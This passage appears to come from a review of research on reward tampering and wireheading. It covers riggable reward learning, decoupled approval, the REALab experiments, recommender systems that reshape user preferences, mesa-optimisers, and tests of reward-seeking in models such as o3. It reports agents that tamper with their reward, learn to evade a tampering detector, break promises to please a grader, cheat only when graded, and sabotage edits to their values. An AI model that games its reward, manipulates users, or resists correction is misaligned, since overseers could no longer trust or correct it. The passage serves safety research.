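Amodei and colleagues proposed *reward pretraining* for cases where an agent can influence its own reward function. The designers train the reward function before the agent starts work, using states labelled with rewards or recordings of good behaviour, and then freeze it. The agent can't affect the training data because people collected it without the agent. But the frozen reward function can't learn anything more, which Amodei and colleagues say may create other vulnerabilities.

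Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that the reward model should keep training on user feedback while the agent trains against it. They cite an Atari experiment in which Borja Ibarz and others froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The learned reward rose during training while the game score plummeted. With continuing feedback, the user could have noticed and corrected the agent's exploitation of the reward model.

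Users can only give feedback on an agent's actions after they happen, so Leike and colleagues also want users to judge hypothetical outcomes before they occur. A stop-gradient can't prevent the agent from tampering with the feedback itself.

### When an agent can rig what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The child would get 10 points under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor one, because banking is easier to succeed at. It knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point, whichever career is right.

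| Choice | Value by the banker function | Value by the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Reward it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because the choice of parent also determines which function will be used to score the child.

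Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. If R_h is the average reward function that the process assigns after a complete history h, then

Σ_h P(h | π) · R_h is the same for every policy π

and this must also hold from any later point in the history. The child's process is riggable, since one policy leads to the banker function and the other to the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every candidate reward function, as the child does.

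An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, the final reward function has a one-half chance of favouring white, so the process is unriggable. The agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

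A stronger condition rules this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but can't change. With μ for a possible environment,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's experience changes its beliefs about which environment it is in, P(μ | h), but its actions don't affect which reward function belongs to each environment, P(R | μ). The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because the child then learns the same fact from either one. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process does not meet the condition but is still unriggable, because the child expects the same average reward function from either parent. When the parents would disagree, however, the child's choice of which one to ask determines its career.

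Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process also matches an uninfluenceable one on average, though the matching process can be odd. In the example of the coin-tossing parents, it assigns the environment where both say "banker" a reward function that no designer would have intended, equal to 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

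Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small gridworld with the parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, or an equal mix of the two reward functions if it asks neither. A comparison agent uses the reward function the mother would name, whether or not it asks her. The table shows the best policies the agents learned, with the mother's answer taken as correct.

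| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Correct reward | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and random | asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random but always the same | asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

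In the first case, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows. In the second case, it avoids the question because if it heard "doctor", it could no longer claim half of the banker's reward.

### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it can't see, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about that reward.

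Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want a rock or a diamond. The reward is 10 for delivering the right object and −10 for the wrong one, so guessing has an expected reward of 0. If the user's answers are right 90% of the time, asking first raises the expected reward to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Forcing the user to say "rock" leaves it at 0, because the user would say "rock" whichever object they wanted, and the agent's belief would stay at 50%.

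This calculation needs a *likelihood*, a rule for how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible intended reward. If the designers' likelihood treats the forced answer as honest, the agent will become 90% confident that the user wants a rock. The agent can't learn the right likelihood from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. Designers can derive one by assuming that users act more or less rationally to get the task done, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted. A wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

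Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal a direct learner may have towards the feedback is to make it more informative. This result relies on the three assumptions behind Claim 2, applied to the feedback instead of the reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible. Wanting more information is usually desirable, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

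### Using the reward that people would have chosen

The other construction is *counterfactual reward*, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an example. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the function itself. If it must instead maximise the function that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own is useless, because what it writes is not evidence of what the other person would have written.

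The designers choose a fixed safe policy. The agent predicts what reward function people would have given it if it had followed that policy, then optimizes that function in the real world. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have set the weights to favour diamonds. It then gathers diamonds and gains nothing by changing the weight tiles.

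The agent needs no likelihood here because it can learn from experience how people update reward functions, provided they would update them the same way in the imagined world. Under the assumptions of Claim 2, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

However, the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. Suppose the agent delivers a diamond, and only then does the user discover that diamonds scratch the floor. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stayed beside the user and no diamond would have moved. The user would have had no complaint, so the agent has no reason to act on the one it receives. This is a serious weakness because unforeseen mistakes are the main reason to keep correcting the reward.

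The choice of safe policy also matters. In the parents' gridworld, the counterfactual agent used for comparison had a safe policy of walking to the mother. If that policy had led to the father, his answer would have counted as correct.

Both constructions can take a lot of computation. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers of either construction have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, an agent that is TI-ignoring towards its learning process. If the process causes trouble, the user can replace it with one that always outputs the present reward function, which leaves an ordinary TI-ignoring current-reward agent.

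### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a remedy that needs only a small change to a standard learning algorithm. A supervisor rates possible actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent maximises only the immediate rating. Normally the supervisor would rate the action that the agent has just taken. If that action corrupts the rating, it gets the credit for the higher number. *Decoupled approval* asks about a separately chosen action instead:

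```
observe the state s
draw an action a from the policy
draw a query k from the same policy, independently of a
carry out a
receive a rating of k, which a may have corrupted
adjust the probability of k according to the rating
```

Suppose the supervisor's true rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to the reported rating. The policy currently picks each action half the time.

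| Action taken | Rating when asked about working | Rating when asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary agent sees only the cases where the query matches the action, so it compares 1 for working with 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. The decoupled agent compares 6 for working with 5 for tampering and learns to work. The difference of 1 is the same as it would be without corruption.

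The proof for policy gradients has the same form. Let δ(s, k) be the true rating and c the corruption. The average update to the policy's parameters φ is

average of [(δ(s, k) + c) · ∂ log π(k | s)/∂φ]

Because a and k are independent, the part containing c equals the average of c times the average of ∂ log π(k | s)/∂φ. The second average is zero because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings, although individual ratings are noisier.

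The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating for every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, where an action might improve only its own rating. In the example, suppose that tampering adds 10 only to ratings for queries about tampering, and that the policy tampers with probability p. Queries about tampering then get an average rating of 10p, and queries about working get 1. Training suppresses tampering when p is below 0.1 and reinforces it when p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee may still hold if such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it. If the corruption replaces every rating with the same number, no algorithm can learn anything from the ratings.

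### The REALab experiments

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) tests these ideas in a simulated 3D world with no protected channel for feedback. The simulator stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. The researchers judge the agent by a separate true reward that the blocks can't affect.

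In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the agent can collect small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens the door to a large apple worth 10, and eating that apple ends the episode. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps. An episode counted as tampering if the reading on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
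|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and immediate ratings. The agent trained this way had no reason to look for the blocks, but it threw blocks it came across on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed more than half of the remaining tampering. The agent with protected rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate to expect without any incentive.

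The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and it ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. It caught every tampering episode by an ordinary agent that wasn't in its training data. An agent trained against it eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with a method that doesn't reward tampering the detector misses.

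The results average only two training runs, but tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for all but the ordinary agents. More seriously, the ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor knew how to do the task. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results nobody has seen. Still, Uesato and colleagues say corruption in REALab doesn't fit the assumption of their proof, so decoupling worked somewhat beyond the conditions under which it is proven to work.

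The later method *MONA* also relies on approval, but its overseer rates the action the agent takes. To limit steering, the approval must not depend on what the action led to. In one of the paper's gridworlds, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice, and *MONA* training didn't. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, and it won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Because of this second limitation, the 2025 paper didn't recommend the method for the systems of its day.

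### When the agent changes what people want

The methods so far assume that the user has a fixed goal and that the agent might distort the evidence about it. An agent can also change the goal. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses "feedback gaming" to mean getting users to give good ratings that don't reflect their interests, and suggests reserving "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes to people's values.

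*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines lasting changes to the reward parameters θ, which describe a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can alter these parameters.

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates them −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates more of them +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they arrive will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have this kind of objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

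Freezing Bob's original preferences prevents the conversion, but only if the designers record them before he changes. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when they train the reward model, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he loses interest by chance. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

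Frozen preferences can also give a system a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that scores everything by his original preferences will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would then rate every moment at −10. This is consistent with the result that some current-reward agents have no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, because the change in Derek's preferences is a side effect of making him a poet.

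Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They differ in whose judgement scores each moment.

| Preferences used for scoring | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at that moment | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Their preferences at the end | ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Their preferences at the start | holds people to views they may outgrow |
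| The preferences they would have had without the AI | gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
| Their preferences at that moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | may allow little except inaction |
| Their preferences at that moment, looking one step ahead | still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | someone has to choose it |
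| Every set they could come to have, each served at least as well as by inaction | may allow nothing except inaction |

Freezing a reward model trained on someone's present judgements roughly corresponds to the third row. It gives the person's present self authority over all their later selves, so it isn't neutral, even though the system ignores all later changes. Using judgements from a later moment instead gives authority to preferences that the system may have produced.

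No policy is best under both of Bob's possible reward functions, because the system should never show him conspiracy theories under his original one and always should under his later one. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. We can't tell from the numbers which reward function is right, because the same numbers could describe influence that seems good, such as a pupil hating the first piano lesson and coming to love playing. Knowing exactly how people's preferences respond to the system wouldn't remove the ambiguity either.

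Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation, but clickbait still earns reward immediately, and the loss of user trust shows up only over a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. But the experiments on hidden incentives in recommenders showed that longer horizons can also reward gradual influence.

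Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, in the last row of the table, allows influence if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. This leaves room for teaching and therapy, where changing people is the purpose. But in Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, and in other cases it may be hard to define inaction. Where nothing else qualifies, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

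## Can a learned planner come to want reward for its own sake?

A learned planner can come to want reward for its own sake, because training shapes what it pursues and reward is one thing it could learn to pursue. A planner wants reward if it chooses plans because it expects them to produce reward, and would choose other plans if that expectation changed. Blocking the gradient into the reward parameters θ doesn't rule this out, since the planner's parameters φ must still learn from the reward. Researchers disagree about how likely this outcome is. Tests published in 2026 found signs of it that grew during reinforcement learning in one large language model, but an attempt to replicate the result on another model failed.

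### Predicting a signal or applying a standard

Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of agent. One predicts the reward signal it will receive and picks actions that make the signal high. The other, an *observation-utility agent*, applies its utility function to the outcomes it predicts. Current-reward optimisation is of the second kind.

The signal-predicting agent has a reason to seize control of its signal. Demski calls this the *easy problem* of wireheading because an observation-utility agent doesn't have this problem. In the *hard problem*, nobody can write down the utility function, so the agent has to learn it from people and can corrupt the feedback they give. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the easy problem is reward function tampering and the hard problem is feedback tampering. The delusion box, which corrupts the inputs to the reward function, fits neither category.

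A stop-gradient protects the function that an observation-utility agent holds, but it leaves a signal-predicting agent with the easy problem.

In the comments on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, two readers disagree about how much the observation-utility design solves. One argues that an agent which judges plans by its present value function will reject every kind of wireheading. A cleaning robot, for example, won't break its camera, because it would then clean up less rubbish. The other replies that this depends on what the value function contains. If designers initialised it with the weights of the language model GPT-3, it might give a high score to "type this command and you will feel amazingly good". Judging plans by the present value function removes the incentive to change that function, but it doesn't prevent wireheading if the function already favours reward.

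### Learning what to value from rewards received

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a realistic agent can't use its true reward function to evaluate imagined futures. It learns what earns reward only by acting and observing the result, much as people sometimes discover that they like a film better the second time. The agent therefore has to learn a value function for its planner to use.

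Byrnes compares this arrangement to an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from some situation and receives −5. The demon, which stands for the learning rule, lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. It doesn't understand the world, so it may lower the value of the wrong thing. The value function takes the place of Demski's utility function, and the reward function only supplies the corrections. The agent makes plans, but not necessarily to get reward. Byrnes objects that even experts write as if reinforcement learning agents plan to maximise future reward, and gives *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* as an example.

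Demski found this reasonable but argued that designers may never be able to provide evidence that rules out the wireheading interpretation. In the gridworld, "diamonds in the goal area are good" and "a high reward signal is good" predict the same rewards as long as the signal is correct. They differ only when the signal is wrong, for instance after the agent steps on the rock tile, and the reward it then receives supports the second interpretation.

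Byrnes's complication can still apply to an agent with a frozen reward network, even though the agent can use that network to score any state it imagines. Such an agent usually also relies on a learned critic, and a stop-gradient doesn't affect the critic's own training, which determines whether the critic assigns value to diamonds or to the signal that accompanies them.

### When the reward signal gets the credit

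Whether an agent comes to value the reward signal itself depends partly on timing. If the learning rule credits whatever the agent was representing just before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to get much of the credit.

The order in which the agent learns things also matters, because the first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit for it. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". For example, a child learns that eating candy feels good, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the feeling. By then the candy already predicts the reward, so the reward is no longer surprising and the brain signals don't become attractive.

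A standard learning rule shows the effect. Let the value estimate be V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the strength of the thought of candy, x₂ is the strength of the thought of a high reward signal, and the weights w₁ and w₂ say how much each thought counts. After a reward r, each weight changes by

w_i ← w_i + α · (r − V) · x_i

If V already equals r, nothing changes. Suppose candy gives a reward of 10. Both thoughts have a strength of 1, except in the third row below.

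| What the agent learns from | Value it gives to candy | Value it gives to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candy first, the signal later | 10 | 0 |
| Both from the start | 5 | 5 |
| Both from the start, with the signal twice as strong | 2 | 8 |
| Candy first, but it pays only 9 times in 10, and the agent can foresee when | 0 | 10 |

The last row is troubling because continued training moves all the value from the candy to the signal. Candy starts with a value of 9, its average reward, which leaves a small error every time. Value moves to the signal because a correct forecast of it removes that error. "Finders Keepers" therefore protects the first concept only while that concept predicts the reward about as well as its rival.

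Byrnes's remaining consideration is that a learner may have a built-in preference for some kinds of predictor. He suspects that it favours simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas, but says he is still confused about how this works in the brain. The third row of the table shows how a stronger input can receive most of the credit. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features play a large part in which unintended goals the agents pursue. This evidence suggests that an agent is more likely to come to want a score displayed on the screen than a number in the computer's memory that it never sees.

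Byrnes expects the agent to have at most a weak drive for reward, meaning that it wants more reward if other things are equal. With a strong drive, it would care only about reward. The learning rule also gives credit to food, friendship and anything else the agent has in mind when rewards arrive. Byrnes thinks nearly all people have only the weak drive, since they want to feel good but care about other things too.

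An agent with only a weak desire for reward can still prefer tampering with its reward signal if doing so yields enough reward. Suppose an agent gives a value of 8 to each diamond delivered and 2 to each point of reward. Delivering one diamond for one point is worth 10, while setting the signal to 6 points and delivering nothing is worth 12. Byrnes suggests using transparency tools to find the signal in the agent's world model and fix the value the agent gives it at neutral. He also suggests making the agent cautious about drastic plans. He still thinks controlling a robot with a reward button is a bad idea, although the robot might or might not want to grab the button.

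An agent may also interfere with its rewards without wanting reward. If it values diamonds and understands that future rewards could edit this value away, it has a reason to sabotage the editing. Byrnes expects such sabotage by default. A reader of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that controlling the rewards would be a perfect way to preserve the present value function. A TI-considering agent has the same incentive, but here the agent protects a value that it learned and nobody chose. Byrnes hopes that training could also lead an agent to endorse being edited.

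### Trained networks with aims of their own

Byrnes assumes that programmers build the planner. But a network that nobody designed as a planner might also learn during training to search for ways to reach some goal. Researchers call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and its goal may differ from the one that training scores. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, AI safety writers Wei Dai and Evan Hubinger disagreed about whether a mesa-optimiser's goal could be the training score itself.

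Dai imagined a network that learns to answer questions from labelled examples. Its goal is a low number in the memory location where the computer stores its loss. During training, this goal leads it to give good answers on a very wide range of questions, because good answers lower the number. Once it understands enough about its computer, it could output a string that exploits a bug to overwrite the number directly.

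Hubinger said he would be very surprised if a learned planner came to want reward for its own sake. He expected trained optimisers to acquire goals that are simple, fast to compute and easy to state in terms of their inputs. For example, evolution made animals averse to pain, which they can feel, but didn't make them want to spread their DNA, which would have required a complicated model of the world. A goal about the memory location that stores reward is complicated in the same way. He made an exception for a network that only pretends to share its designers' goal during training. Such a network might tamper with its reward, but only as a means to some other goal.

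Dai answered that simple goals score worse when the training data are varied enough. With enough data and computing power, training should therefore eventually produce a network that cares about the stored loss, although Dai thought one that only pretends to care might well appear first.

Another reader described how a good goal could drift. Suppose a network's goal is to give accurate answers. As it learns about itself, it finds the memory location that holds the official answers and learns that accurate answers always match them. Its goal might then attach partly to the official answers. Errors in the labels would strengthen that attachment. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a network that aims for the truth matches 980 labels, while one that aims to match the labels, and can predict the mistakes, matches all 1,000. This is the same case as the last row of the candy table, with the label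 in place of the signal.

Much of the disagreement is about how complicated the goal is for a particular learner. Hubinger's argument is strongest for a network that would have to work out from scratch that it runs on a computer, and weaker for a language model that already knows about graders and training. Hubinger assumes that reward-seeking is a complicated goal, whereas Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* assumes that it is simple and needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. But the two sides may partly be talking about different goals. "Do what the grader likes" is much simpler than "lower the number at this memory address", and it gives a less direct reason to attack the computer.

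Dai's scenario would play out the same way with a stop-gradient. Training selects the network's goal because it produces good answers on ordinary questions, so the gradient doesn't need to reinforce altering the labels. A network with that goal has a reason to overwrite the number.

### Could a value function defer to its planner?

Another writer later suggested a related possibility to Byrnes, that a clever planner could end up serving its own goals while the value function rated its plans highly. Byrnes thought a world model was unlikely to develop a whole planning agent inside it spontaneously, because programmers would design the training to search for plausible models of the world, which is a poor way to search for arbitrary programs.

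The other writer then proposed a more gradual route. A simple value function is bad at judging unfamiliar, abstract plans. The planner tends to find better plans when it considers what its goals are, so the value function learns to favour doing so. The planner also starts to predict how well each plan would serve those goals. These predictions are more accurate than the value function's own estimates, so the value function learns to copy them. From then on, the planner's beliefs about its goals determine how plans are valued.

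Byrnes replied that the value function is roughly a long table of good and bad associations, and that a thought's value is the sum of the entries that apply to it. The thought of getting up to eat candy gains points for the candy and loses some for standing up while tired. Thoughts about one's own goals get their points from the same table, and past rewards set the entries. He suspected that the other writer was treating parts of a machine as intelligent agents.

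However, the planner's forecast can still determine the result of a simple sum. Suppose candy contributes 3 points and standing up contributes −2, so the agent gets up. Now add the planner's forecast that this plan will harm its goals, which contributes −4 points times a weight w. With w = 0.1, the total is 0.6 and the agent still gets up. Raising w to 1 brings the total to −3, so the forecast outweighs the other two terms and the agent stays seated. Past rewards do set w, as Byrnes says, but they will set it high if the forecasts have been reliable.

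The danger is then limited to situations unlike those in training, where the agent can act on a bad forecast before any reward corrects it. The other writer conceded that the planner's goals probably wouldn't differ much from the value function's in cases the value function can evaluate. The two still disagreed about what happens in other cases.

A stop-gradient helps somewhat here, because without one the planner's training could raise w directly whenever that made its plans score higher. With one, w can change only through the value function's own training, but that training will still raise w if the planner's forecasts are accurate. To prevent deference altogether, the designers would have to keep the planner's forecasts out of the value function's inputs, as Dreamer 4 keeps the task out of its world model. The value function would then have to evaluate difficult plans without its best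 source of information.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do the task whenever the grader rewards doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, which excludes habits that merely happen to earn reward.

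The method starts with two copies of the same language model. The researchers train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which imply that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. They train the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then give both copies the same coding tasks. For a style f, the basic measure is

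gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it uses f when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. Following the grader could then have been an attempt to please the user. The documents also never show an AI system following the preference, because the model might imitate that system.

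Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

They then tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the run. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

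In a more serious test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish its task only by breaking that promise. According to the documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
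|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader rewards. Its 87% rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before reading any documents, so the new belief about honesty caused most of the change. That suggests its honest behaviour depended on what it thought would earn reward. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

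Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This supports one part of Dai's argument, since it means that keeping track of the grader helped the model score well.

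This kind of reinforcement learning sends no gradient into the grader, which is equivalent to having a gradient block. The o3 checkpoints still became more responsive to the grader.

The test doesn't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, because it is designed to count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval as an end in itself or to avoid modification. The promise test also didn't involve tampering, because the model acted on its beliefs about the grader but didn't alter it. The results come mostly from coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

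In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 findings, but it means that reinforcement learning with automatic graders doesn't always produce a measurable reward-seeker.

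A model may also seek reward only in situations that look like training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests without hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

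### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward never mentions it. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + η · (r − r̄), where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is a small step size. The average level of any trait z then changes by

Δz̄ = η · Cov(z, r)

The covariance Cov(z, r) is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those and 50% of the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, so with η = 1, one step raises the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader from 10% to 12.7%.

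This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests it on a small table of actions trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action and never on the trait, but the trait still rose when it was correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. It couldn't spread if no action had it. The equation closely matched the changes in the trait.

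The essay *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to study when training selects for thinking about reward over habits that earn reward without such thought. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, and enough variety lets it dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The amount of variety needed follows a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

In a simple model, a planner thinks about the reward in a share q of its attempts and uses the right task-specific trick in a share p, and both work equally well. Policy-gradient training strengthens a rare strategy roughly in proportion to how often the planner tries it. Each trick is strengthened in only one of N environments, whereas thinking about the reward is strengthened in all of them. Reward-seeking therefore grows faster than any one trick once N · q exceeds p. With p = 1% and q = 0.01%, that takes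 more than 100 environments, or more than 1,000 if q is ten times smaller.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The calculation above implies the same, because when a fixed amount of training is divided among more environments, each trick gets less practice but reward-seeking gets as much as before.

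The usual remedy for a bad goal is to add training situations where the bad goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail for reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also scores well in the new situations.

The prediction depends on how easily reward-seeking transfers between environments. According to a reader of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking is the easiest strategy to learn if it transfers more easily than the planner can learn the separate skills. Useful general skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer, so varied training doesn't favour reward-seeking alone. Training can also only strengthen reward-seeking if the planner thinks about reward at least occasionally, as many language models already do. A small planner trained from scratch in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld may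 have no concept of a reward signal, even if it has learned to step on the weight tiles.

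## What happens when a language model helps to produce its own reward?

When a language model helps produce its own reward, training often raises the reward while the model's work gets worse. Freezing the judge prevents some of these failures, but a model can learn to exploit a frozen judge. The most successful remedies used judgements from outside the model, sometimes for only a small share of its output.

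These experiments are relevant to gradient blocking because they vary how separate the judge is from the model it judges. Unlike a planning agent, most of the models have no explicit planner or world model. Their training uses only the value of the judge's score, as REINFORCE does, so no gradient flows through the score into the reward parameters θ. The experiments therefore test how a model can still affect its reward when a stop-gradient is in place, through what it writes and through any weights it shares with the judge.

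### A model that writes its own grade

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting first work out when tampering beats honest work. They consider an agent whose reward, between 0 and 1, depends on what it observes and not on the true state of the world. They assume that some tampering action always yields a reward of 1 and is available in every state, while honest actions yield at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. With discount γ, an agent that always tampers collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as it can collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The advantage of tampering is therefore at least

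1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task

This is positive for every γ, and it grows as the agent gets worse at the task. An agent that could earn 0.9 per step without tampering gains 0.1 by tampering, while one that could earn 0.2 gains 0.8.

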